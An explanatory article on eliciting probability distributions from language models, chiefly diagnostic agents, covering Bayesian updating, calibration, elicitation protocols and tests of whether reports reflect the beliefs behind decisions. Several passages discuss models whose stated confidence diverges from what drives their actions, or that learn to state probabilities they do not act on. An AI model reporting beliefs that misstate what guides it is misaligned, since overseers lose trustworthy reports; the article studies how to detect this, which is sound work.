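# Stated belief distributions from language models, and whether they track how the models update

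## What a stated belief distribution is and what it could be a report of

A stated belief distribution is the set of probabilities a language model gives for a list of candidate answers when asked. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In medical diagnosis, for example, a patient describes a symptom, and the model lists the diseases that could explain it with a probability for each. The model then asks a question or orders a test, reads the result, and states the probabilities again. After several rounds, the developer has one record of the questions, tests and final diagnosis, and another of the probabilities stated at each step. Whether the second record shows what the model thought at each step depends on what it is checked against.

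*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical case. An agent (a language model that can take actions as well as write) assessed a 28-year-old man with upper abdominal pain. It listed pancreatitis with a confidence of 0.7 and peptic ulcer disease with 0.2. It then ordered the appropriate tests for pancreatitis, diagnosed it, and stopped without looking for its cause.

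Language models are prone to stopping too early, which in medicine is called premature closure. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five leading models medical exam questions with the correct choice removed. The models still picked one of the remaining choices 55–81% of the time on one question set and 53–82% on another.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a medical model may ask too few questions because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it treats each further question as a burden on the patient, and that the remedies differ. A log of the model's stated probabilities could help a developer tell which is happening. An entry of 0.95 on thin evidence would suggest overconfidence, while an entry of 0.6 followed immediately by a final diagnosis would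 suggest reluctance to ask. Both inferences fail if the stated probability is unrelated to what made the model stop asking.

Some systems already act on the probabilities that models state. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the baseline consultation ends as soon as the diagnosing agent reports at least 95% confidence. The system in *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) computes the entropy of the reported distribution, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is high when the probability is spread over many diseases and low when it is concentrated on one. A controller lets the agent finish only if the entropy is low enough and the agent has looked at enough of the patient's record, because a model may report confidence before it has gathered much evidence. Zeng and colleagues also warn that a concentrated distribution need not be correct or well calibrated. The forecasting agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured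 Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes an updated probability into its tool calls, and the one in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has a notebook tool for recording a probability for each option.

### Bayes' rule in one worked case

To judge whether a log changes as it should, one needs a standard for how probabilities ought to change. Bayes' rule is that standard. It starts from a prior, the probability of each candidate before the new finding, and a likelihood, the probability of seeing that finding if the candidate were true. Multiply the two for each candidate, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

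P(candidate | finding) = P(candidate) × P(finding | candidate) ÷ (sum of the same product over all candidates)

The result is the posterior. Take three candidate diseases, A, B and C, and a finding that is rare in A and common in B.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of the finding | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

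The products sum to 0.42, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column, where B overtakes A. Entropy falls only from 1.49 bits to 1.41, because probability has moved between diagnoses but is about as spread out as before. A controller that used only entropy would barely detect that the leading diagnosis had changed.

Differences between probabilities are an awkward measure of how far evidence has moved a belief, because they depend on where the belief started. Evidence that favours a disease four to one takes it from 50% to 80%, but takes a disease that started at 1% only to about 4%. Odds avoid this problem. The odds of B against A are 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 before the finding and 2.4 after it, and this fourfold increase equals the ratio of the two likelihoods (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds go from −0.51 to 0.88, a step of 1.39, which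 is the natural logarithm of 4. Because the same finding adds the same amount from any starting point, a belief update in log-odds measures the weight a person or model gave to the evidence, separately from their initial belief.

### What a report can be compared with

The posterior in the table is a reference posterior, derived from a prior and likelihoods that the experimenter knows. Comparing a report with it shows whether the reported probabilities are correct given the evidence. Outside artificial tasks, however, nobody knows the true likelihoods exactly. Agreement with the reference posterior also reveals little about the model, which could report correct probabilities and then act on something else. Yamin and colleagues therefore distinguish three quantities: the true posterior, the subjective belief that guides the agent's actions, and the elicited belief that the agent reports. A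 report can differ from the true posterior because the model is wrong, or it can misstate the model's subjective belief.

The other comparisons are with something in the model itself, and following them requires knowing a little about how a model works. A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again. In an example from *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024), a model is asked who directed *Fight Club*. One pass may produce "David", and the next, with "David" now in the sequence, may produce "Fincher". A setting called temperature, which the user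 chooses, makes the probabilities used in sampling more or less even.

A language model samples a stated probability the same way it samples any other text. When it writes "70%", another sample might have given "60%" or "85%". The model's chance of writing "70%" is a different probability from the 70% it states.

Token probabilities also allow a comparison with the answer distribution, which is the probability that the model would give each candidate as its answer. One can estimate it by asking the same question many times, so that 95 answers of "Fincher" in 100 trials count as 95%, or read it directly from the token probabilities. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the token probabilities. Its benchmark contains 1,050 published medical cases. The model sees the findings of each case one at a time, and at each turn it either waits or commits to one of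 ten diagnoses. The researchers copy the conversation so that the measurement doesn't affect the original. They then fill in the start of the copy's answer up to where the diagnosis belongs, record the probability of each of the ten names, and rescale these to sum to 1.

Feng and colleagues call the result the model's internal belief, but others dispute that interpretation. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that token probabilities concern the next token, not how strongly the model believes anything, so a further argument has to connect the two. Keeling and Street show that this connection is hard to make because "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm the same claim and split the probability between them, and because two wordings of one question can give different figures.

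Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. They are computed afresh for each text, whereas the weights are set during training. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some quantity from the activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes recovered the contents of each square of the board with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe trained to predict the likely final diagnosis would give an estimate to compare with the distribution the model states. Yamin and colleagues caution that training a probe requires labelled examples, so some of what it finds may come from the labels rather than the model.

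A model's beliefs can also be inferred from its decisions. Suppose that missing a disease is r times as bad as treating a healthy person. If the probability of disease is p, withholding treatment has an expected loss of p × r and treating has an expected loss of 1 − p, so treatment is the better choice whenever p exceeds 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the threshold is 20%, and a model that withholds treatment acts as though its probability were below that. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) varies r across prompts. Each decision gives an upper or lower bound on the implied probability, and decisions at different values of r can narrow the range.

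This inference assumes, however, that the model weighs errors by the stated costs. A model that gave false alarms twice their stated weight would have a treatment threshold of one third. It would decline to treat at p = 0.25, and an observer who assumed the stated costs would infer a belief under 20%. Yamin and colleagues avoid assuming any particular costs by testing for sufficiency, that is, whether the action carries information about the disease that the report left out.

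These targets can disagree, which matters when a study has measured only one of them. Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the point at which the evidence singled out one diagnosis. Among the pairs of runs that reached that point, the answer distributions were nearly identical (a divergence of 0.009 to 0.044, where 0 means no difference), yet across all cases the shuffling changed the final outcome 29.0–52.9% of the time. In the unshuffled runs, the answer distribution gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86 at that point, but the models often committed too soon or kept waiting. These averages make the models look somewhat better than they were, because they exclude every run in which the model had already committed. Even so, a report that matched the answer distribution perfectly would have been a poor predictor of what these models did next.

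Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but that text may not be a reliable check on the report. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, advise against treating a written rationale as direct access to the computation behind an answer, because a plausible rationale may omit the factors that produced it. The written reasoning does influence the answer, though. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each version of the reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case was associated with which version of the reasoning preceded them. Two log entries can therefore differ even when no evidence has arrived between them, and a genuine update has to be distinguished from that noise.

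### Levels and updates

Four properties of a report are easy to run together. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true: of all the claims to which a model gives 80%, about 80% should be true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

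ECE = Σ (|B| ÷ N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Suppose 60 of 100 diagnoses have an average confidence of 0.9, and 42 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.7. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.6, and 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Feng and colleagues applied the formula to answer distributions from seven models and found errors between 31.3% and 78.0%. With reasoning mode switched on, the error rose in every model, to between 39.7% and 90.1%. Their version uses only the highest of the ten probabilities, as is common, so it doesn't measure how a model divides the remaining probability among the other diseases it has not ruled out.

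Discrimination is the ability to rank cases. A standard measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher number than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if it gives 0.51 to every sick patient and 0.49 to every healthy one. A model that gives every patient the average rate of the disease is calibrated but can't tell patients apart.

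Neither property establishes whether a report is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the state that drives the model's behaviour, even if the report is inaccurate. Yamin and colleagues observe that a decision-maker may sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs, and that further training could teach a model to state probabilities that do not guide its decisions. Keeling and Street cite a related worry from earlier work on calibration, that a model could score well by imitating a well-calibrated speaker.

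Tracking concerns change. A report tracks a quantity if it moves when the quantity moves, by the right amount. It can do this while being wrong at every step. Imagine a model that always gives B twice the weight it deserves. Before the finding its weights are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, which scale to 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. After the finding they scale to 0.15, 0.73 and 0.12. Set that beside the reference posterior and beside another report, one that gives the final posterior both before and after the finding:

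| | A, B, C before | A, B, C after | Change in log-odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference posterior | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Report that doubles B | 0.38, 0.46, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.73, 0.12 | 1.39 |
| Report that never moves | 0.24, 0.57, 0.19 | 0.24, 0.57, 0.19 | 0 |

The report that doubles B gives the wrong probabilities but the right updates. A developer could safely use it to learn which findings mattered, but not to decide when to stop the consultation. A stopping rule set at 70% would end the consultation with the true probability of B at 0.57.

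If a study checked only final reports, a model that gave the correct final probabilities from the start and never changed them would get a perfect score, even though its reports showed no update. A model could give nearly constant reports like these if it recognised a published case from the opening lines, or if it settled on an answer and ignored the rest of the case.

Designers of diagnostic systems have run into the same problem in practice. *MedClarify* (2026) applies Bayes' rule explicitly after each patient reply, on the ground that adding the reply to the case does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores will change in line with the evidence. *MedAction* (2026) includes a measure of whether the tests ordered in one turn changed the list of candidate diagnoses in the next. Such a measure would detect a report that never changes, but it would not show whether a change was the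 right size.

A claim that stated beliefs track a model's updates also has to specify which updates, those behind the model's decisions or those Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a model's decisions overreact to every new test result. A log of stated beliefs that was faithful to those decisions would also overreact, departing from Bayes' rule each time. A log that followed Bayes' rule would look better but mislead the developer about what the model was going to do. The faithful log is the useful one for finding out why a model stops asking questions.

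### Whether "belief" is the right word

Calling a stated distribution faithful assumes that the model contains something for it to be faithful to, which some writers deny. In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue that when a language model is asked how confident it is, "the answer is more text". On their account, the model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they do. All three work for a company that promotes a rival kind of model, and the paper argues for that kind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a broader philosophical argument that models lack the beliefs and intentions that would give their words meaning.

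Murray Shanahan's position, often grouped with these, is about when the word "belief" applies. He thinks it applies primarily to creatures that investigate, learn something, and change what they do, and that it fits a system better the more of this the system can do. A diagnostic agent that orders a test and reads the result can do some of it. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he wrote that a bare model only predicts sequences and that a simple question-answering system built on one does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected the reading on which models are "just" next-token predictors.

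The main opposing view is interpretationism. As Lederman and Mahowald state it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it does explains its behaviour well. It does not matter what the system is made of, how it works inside or whether it is conscious. Smolin and Wilder build on a stricter version from Goldstein and Lederman, which requires that the system's actions be predictable on the hypothesis that it is rational and has those beliefs. They put 16 differently worded questions to each model about each of several hundred cases, and tried to account for all the responses to a case with a single number representing the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, a number inferred from answers about probability predicted the model's decisions, and a number inferred from decisions predicted the answers about probability, ranking cases correctly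 80–95% of the time. The method worked much less well for weaker models.

Some philosophers think a belief must be an internal state, not just something we attribute to a model to predict its behavior. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a model's internal representation counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing output. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence, and that current methods might fail to measure them even if they exist.

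A model generates its stated probabilities as text, just as it generates its diagnosis. The objection that a report is only more text would be damaging if those probabilities were disconnected from anything else the model does. Yamin and colleagues raise this possibility, which experiments can test. Smolin and Wilder's result counts against it for the strongest models, although they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every number they report and still reject the word "belief". Their evidence also comes from single decisions about a fixed set of facts, whereas a diagnostic log runs over many turns, with new findings at each.

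## How the report is collected, inside or outside the task conversation

A developer who wants to log a model's probabilities over many turns has to decide when to ask for them and whether to include the model's earlier reports in each request. The developer controls both because, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, each request is independent, and software creates a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with the new one. Everything the model receives in a request is its context, and a report can influence a later turn only if it is in the context for that turn.

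### Five ways to ask

The easiest way to collect the report is to add a field to the response that contains the answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models trivia questions and had each return an answer and a confidence in one JSON object, a standard format for labelled data. The order of the fields matters because the model writes one token at a time. If the answer comes first, the number measures confidence in a choice the model has already made, whereas probabilities that come first become part of the text that leads to the answer. Either way, software usually sends the whole response back on the next turn, so the report stays in the context.

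A logging tool, like the forecasting notebook in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, separates the report from the answer. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing the function's name and inputs, as a diagnostic agent does to order a test. Requiring a log entry before every test measures the model's state just before it acts. If the model chooses when to log, the record covers only those moments. The developer can hide the entries from the patient, which makes the tool a side channel, but they normally stay in the model's context. So when two consecutive entries match, the developer can't tell whether the new finding changed nothing or the model copied its last entry.

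A follow-up question is a new message in the same conversation. For example, after the model orders a test, the software asks how likely each disease is. The model's choice of test is already in the context, so the model may give probabilities that fit the choice even if no such probabilities led to it. The software can ask before or after it shows the test result, and asking both times shows how the stated probabilities change with that result. Each question and answer stays in the conversation and may change what the model does next.

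A forked query asks the question in a copy of the conversation, so neither the question nor the answer enters the original. It therefore measures what the model would report if asked at that point. Feng and colleagues used copies to read token probabilities, and the same method works for stated probabilities. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a series of consultations in which language models play doctors seeing a child with sudden obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Their software pauses between consultations, asks an agent whether infection triggered the illness, and keeps the exchange out of the normal flow of messages. Because every copy starts from the same place, the developer can also ask twenty times and average the reports, which removes much of the sampling noise.

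The last option is a fresh conversation that contains the same evidence but none of the model's own earlier messages. Clinical experiments that compare reports with decisions have used this design. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a variant in which a separate request contained the question, the answer options and the model's earlier answer. A fresh conversation measures what the model concludes when it reads all the evidence at once, which can differ from the state the original run had reached. If an agent settled on disease A early and then ignored a finding that favoured B, a fork may still report A while a fresh conversation reports B, and only the fork would help explain why the agent stopped asking questions.

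### Whether a fork can copy hidden reasoning

The developers of many current models hide most of the written reasoning from users. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities depend partly on this reasoning, so a fork of the conversation that leaves it out may produce a different report.

The main programming interfaces let a developer pass the model's reasoning on without reading it. Anthropic hides the text by default on Claude 5 and later models and offers a summary on request. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude on Amazon's cloud service, the full text comes back encrypted, and the developer can return it with the next request. OpenAI also supplies encrypted reasoning, or lets the developer continue from a saved response by its identifier. To fork the conversation, the software can send the belief question as one continuation of a saved response and the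 next task step as another. Attaching the question to OpenAI's shared conversation object would undo this separation, because that object stores messages for later turns.

Even if the reasoning is passed on, the model may not use it. By default, OpenAI makes reasoning from all turns available to GPT-5.6, but only reasoning from the current turn available to earlier models. With o3 and o4-mini, the system discards reasoning at the end of each turn, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. The original run loses this reasoning too, so a fork made between turns lacks nothing the original would have had.

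However, if the conversation is forked in the middle of a turn, the copy can lose reasoning that the original still has. An agent that orders a test through a tool is still in the same turn when it reads the result. A developer's forum post, *Responses API Context Management*, quotes OpenAI's instructions to return all the reasoning since the last user message in that situation, and its warning that the model does not receive reasoning from older turns. A belief question sent as a user message would start a new turn, so on a model that still works this way, the copy would lose the reasoning from the interrupted turn.

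Anthropic has added a different restriction to stop people from using Claude's reasoning to train other models. Its *Preserved thinking* lists four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on which new accounts can't edit the messages, tools or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) around a block of reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. On Fable 5.1, accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 count as new, and the interface returns an error when one of them edits the history.

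A fork that only adds a question at the end leaves the earlier text unchanged, but adding a logging tool changes that text, as does deleting old log entries to stop the model from copying them. Anthropic still supports some legitimate edits by other means. A developer could also include the logging tool in the original run from the start, but that run would then include the measurement.

### What the model writes down

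The most direct format is one probability per candidate. If each candidate has a separate prompt, the probabilities may not add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six models about four answer options one at a time, though only one option could be right. The four probabilities added up to between about 135% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked.

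Normalisation turns such numbers into a distribution by dividing each one by the total:

p(candidate) = reported number ÷ (sum of the reported numbers)

Normalising reports of 90, 60 and 50 gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. This preserves the ratio between any two diseases, so it doesn't affect the change in log-odds of B against A. But it loses the original total. Reports of 45, 30 and 25 give the same distribution, although the first set implies far more confidence in each disease, so a log should keep the raw numbers. Reports of exactly 0 also need care, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

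A ranked list with confidences suits open-ended diagnosis, where nobody has fixed the candidates in advance. In the examination case described earlier, the agent's two confidences added up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to diseases it did not list, so an analyst who rescaled the two numbers to sum to 1 would be assuming that no other disease was possible.

Some researchers ask for words instead of numbers. Kumaran and colleagues offered ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of 0.1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) converted thirteen phrases to single numbers, from 0.02 for "Almost No Chance" to 0.95 for "Almost Certain". "Likely" and "Probably" both became 0.7, and no phrase fell between 0.25 ("Probably Not") and 0.5 ("About Even"). A move from "Likely" to "Probably" would therefore show no update, and a move from "Probably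 Not" to "About Even" would appear to double the model's probability.

A Likert scale is a short series of ordered steps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a seven-step scale, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced the steps evenly from 0 to 1. Even spacing makes averaging easy but distorts updates. Moving from 0.5 to 0.67 adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and moving from 0.67 to 0.83 adds about 0.9. The last step, to "very high", adds an infinite amount because the conversion treats "very high" as certainty.

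### Candidates that appear midway

A diagnostic agent may think of a fourth disease, D, halfway through a consultation. If the log covers only A, B and C, any probability given to D must come from those three, so their probabilities will fall even though no evidence has counted against them. An "other" category prevents this by reserving some probability for diseases the model has not named. When the model names D, D's probability should come out of "other".

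The table below shows a possible log for the three-candidate case, with invented reports and 0.20 set aside for "other". If the finding is as likely under "other" as it is on average under A, B and C, the reference posterior after the finding is 0.19 for A, 0.46 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.20 for "other".

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | First symptom | New finding | Model named D |
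| Protocol | Fork | Fork | Fork |
| Wording and scale | Version 1, 0–100 | Version 1, 0–100 | Version 1, 0–100 |
| Last message copied | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Hidden reasoning copied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw report | A 40, B 25, C 15, other 20 | A 20, B 50, C 15, other 20 | A 20, B 50, C 15, D 12, other 8 |
| Raw total | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Normalised report | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.48, 0.14, 0.19 | 0.19, 0.48, 0.14, 0.11, 0.08 |
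| Next action in the original | Orders a test | Names D | Orders a test for D |

The ratio of B to A rises from 0.625 in the first entry to 2.5 in the second. This fourfold increase matches the weight of the evidence, although the model has rounded its numbers. The ratio correctly stays the same in the third entry, because no new finding has arrived. The reference posterior for the "other" category rests on an assumption, though, because nobody can say exactly how likely a finding is under an unnamed disease.

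### How far the scale moves the number

Models mostly use a few values on the scale they are given. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in their answers to questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were right.

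Such rounding is a bigger problem for tracking updates than for a one-off confidence score. Evidence that favours a disease by three to two should raise its probability from 0.88 to about 0.92. A model that writes 90 for both would show no update, and the logged number could stay the same through several such findings.

Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones modestly better than the usual 0 to 100 in every model. On their measure, where 1 means that the confidence captures all the information available, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, so that 90 meant three quarters of the way from no confidence to certainty, the models still chose numbers near the top. This suggests that the models partly choose familiar numbers rather than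 working out a position on the scale. The experiment covered only confidence in single answers, so it does not establish that 0 to 20 is best for a distribution over several diseases.

### How far wording and placement move it

Xia and colleagues tested the effect of wording by varying first the instruction to answer the question, using ten versions, and then the request for a confidence, using seven. Three of the seven changed the numerical scale, two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered the list of thirteen phrases. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences given for the same answer. It was 0.986 (a standard deviation of 0.014) when the answer instruction varied and 0.913 (a standard deviation of 0.087) when the confidence request varied. Part of the larger deviation comes from converting words to numbers. A model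 that always chose the top of the scale would get a confidence of 1 from the five numerical versions and 0.95 from the two lists, a standard deviation of about 0.02.

A high robustness score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always wrote 95 would score a perfect 1. Xia and colleagues checked for this and found that a model's confidences differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers. Some individual cases were also far more extreme than the averages. One Mistral model gave equivalent answers to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten versions of the instruction, but stated a confidence of 1 five times and 0 the other five.

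Meyer and colleagues kept 99 answers from each of two models unchanged and asked for the confidence in them again with two new prompts. One paraphrased the original request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for 4–9% of the answers it crossed 0.8. A consultation that stopped at 80% would therefore sometimes end or continue because of the wording alone. The researchers couldn't set the temperature for one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, so some of its movement may be sampling noise.

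They also compared confidence reported in the same response as the answer with confidence reported in reply to a second request. DeepSeek Flash was right 91% of the time, but its average confidence in the second request was 0.78, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.13. Sonnet's error rose from 0.05 to 0.07. A developer who switched from a confidence field in the response to a follow-up question partway through a project could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

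The form of the question can matter even more when it changes which possibilities the model considers. In Moore and colleagues' simulation, when the agent playing a paediatrician had to choose between "skeptical", "neutral" and "believes" after the third consultation, it was sceptical. When they first asked for ten possible diagnoses, the result at the same point was PANS, a label for sudden-onset syndromes of this kind. This was a single invented case, and naming a syndrome is not quite the same as endorsing a cause, but the difference is a reason to record the exact question in a log.

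### Who the answer seems to come from

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message, and then asked how confident the model was in it. They did this for all four options of each question, so most of the answers attributed to the model were wrong and the model had not necessarily chosen any of them. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

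| How they measured confidence | Average gap, six open models | Gap, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Seven-step Likert scale | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied a great deal between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35.4 points in the larger Qwen model. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the effect. The researchers recommend presenting the answer as the user's, since this made the models less overconfident. This is sensible advice for calibration, but less clearly so for faithfulness, because in the original run the answer is the model's own, and any extra confidence that comes with that may also affect what the model does next.

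A fork keeps the model's earlier diagnosis in the model's own message, while a fresh conversation either leaves it out or presents it as someone else's. The two reports could therefore differ even if the model used the evidence in the same way in both.

A constant bias in favour of one disease would cancel out when a developer looked only at updates, as it did for the report that doubled B. But if the bias were towards whichever disease the model last named, the extra confidence would move from A to B when the model's working diagnosis switched, and the log would overstate the weight the model gave to the finding that caused the switch.

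## What a comparison of reports and decisions can prove in theory

Comparing a report with a decision is difficult when nobody knows how the model weighs its errors. A model that reports a 30% chance of heart disease and then treats the patient may believe the risk is higher than it reports, or it may put a lot of weight on not missing heart disease. Yamin and colleagues avoid guessing at these weights by asking whether there are any preferences under which a roughly rational agent could hold the reported belief and act as the model did. If there are none, the report can't be the belief behind the decisions.

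The method uses three facts about each of many patients: the probability the model reports, the action it chooses when given the same evidence in a separate conversation, and whether the patient has the disease.

### The perturbed utility maximiser

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent assigns a utility to every combination of action and true state, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Language models are less consistent than this, and may choose differently when asked the same thing twice. Yamin and colleagues therefore use a looser description from economics, the perturbed utility maximiser. This agent chooses a probability for each action, and weighs the expected utility of the mixture against a cost that depends on the mixture itself:

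q(x) = the λ that maximises Σₐ λₐ × [Σ_θ P(θ | x) × u(a, θ)] − C(λ)

Here x is the evidence, θ is the true state, P(θ | x) is the agent's belief, u(a, θ) is the utility of action a in that state, and λ is a candidate mixture, meaning a set of action probabilities. The cost C is strictly convex, which means that a blend of two different mixtures always has a lower cost than the average of their costs, so there is a single best mixture.

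In the earlier case, missing a disease carries a loss of 4 and treating a healthy person a loss of 1. At a belief of 0.3, treating has the lower expected loss (0.7 against 1.2), so a perfect maximiser would treat every such patient. If C is Σ λ ln λ, which is lowest when probability is spread evenly over the actions, the formula gives the logit model, and the agent treats with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62. At the threshold belief of 0.2, it treats half the time.

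Other choices of C describe other agents. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) uses this class because it covers both people whose tastes vary at random and people who like to randomise. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) connects such choice models to agents for whom processing information takes effort. C can also measure how far the agent departs from a default policy, as in much of language model training. A failed test is informative because it rules out every agent in this broad class.

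The utility u can depend on the action and the state but not on the evidence text. Otherwise, an analyst could explain any behaviour by saying that, for each text, the model prefers the action it took, and even a model with no beliefs would pass. The restriction does require a judgement about what counts as belief. For example, a model might treat older patients more readily because its utility gives more weight to their health. If age predicts the disease, its choices look the same as those of a model that assigns older patients a higher probability of being ill. Yamin and colleagues count anything in the decisions that predicts the disease as part of the belief.

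### Sufficiency

In the formula, the evidence affects the agent's choice only through its belief. Two patients about whom the agent has the same belief b therefore have the same chance of treatment, whatever else differs between them, including whether they are ill:

P(treat | b, ill) = P(treat | b, healthy) = q(b)

By Bayes' rule, an action that is equally likely in ill and healthy patients is no evidence of illness. So if the report is the agent's belief, the action can't help to predict the disease once the report is known, a property called sufficiency. The derivation doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. Yamin and colleagues show that it also holds under prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities.

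Now take 100 patients for whom a model reports 0.5.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not treated | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The report of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since 50 of the 100 patients are ill. But the model treats 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones, and both figures would be 50% if it were acting on a belief of 0.5. Its decisions therefore depended on information about who was ill that was missing from the report. Recalibrating the reports wouldn't add that information, because all 100 patients would still have the same number.

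Yamin and colleagues measure the size of such a failure in two ways. First, they compare how well a statistical model predicts the disease from the report alone with how well it does from the report and the action together. In the example, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0.8 for treated patients and 0.2 for the rest gives 0.16, which is 36% lower. Second, they estimate the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the action adds about the disease once the report is known. Here it is 0.28 bits, out of 1 bit of uncertainty. On their four clinical tasks, every model failed by the second measure, though the strongest models' reports left out relatively little information.

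A model can fail this test without hiding anything. A model that has a belief of 0.88 in some cases and 0.92 in others, but writes 90 for both, would fail if it treated the 0.92 cases more often. Sampling noise can also cause a failure, because even when one belief produces both the report and the decision, the decision can contain information about that belief that noise removed from the report. A failed test therefore shows that the reported number is not the belief behind the decisions, but not that the model has no such belief. Smolin and Wilder allow for such noise by inferring a single number from many responses and treating the report as one imprecise measurement of it.

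### Cyclic monotonicity

A belief that guides action should also change what the agent does when it changes. Let v be the list of expected utilities of the actions at one belief and v′ the list at another, and let q and q′ be the agent's action probabilities at each. At the first belief the agent preferred q to q′, and at the second it preferred q′ to q:

q·v − C(q) ≥ q′·v − C(q′)

q′·v′ − C(q′) ≥ q·v′ − C(q)

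Adding these inequalities cancels the costs and leaves (q′ − q)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0. Between the two beliefs, probability shifts on balance towards the actions whose expected utility has risen relative to the others. The same argument works for any loop of beliefs. The general condition, called cyclic monotonicity, is that total expected utility cannot rise if the agent uses the action probabilities from each belief at the next belief in the loop. According to *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016), with only two actions this reduces to ordinary monotonicity, in which the agent takes an action more often as its advantage over the other grows.

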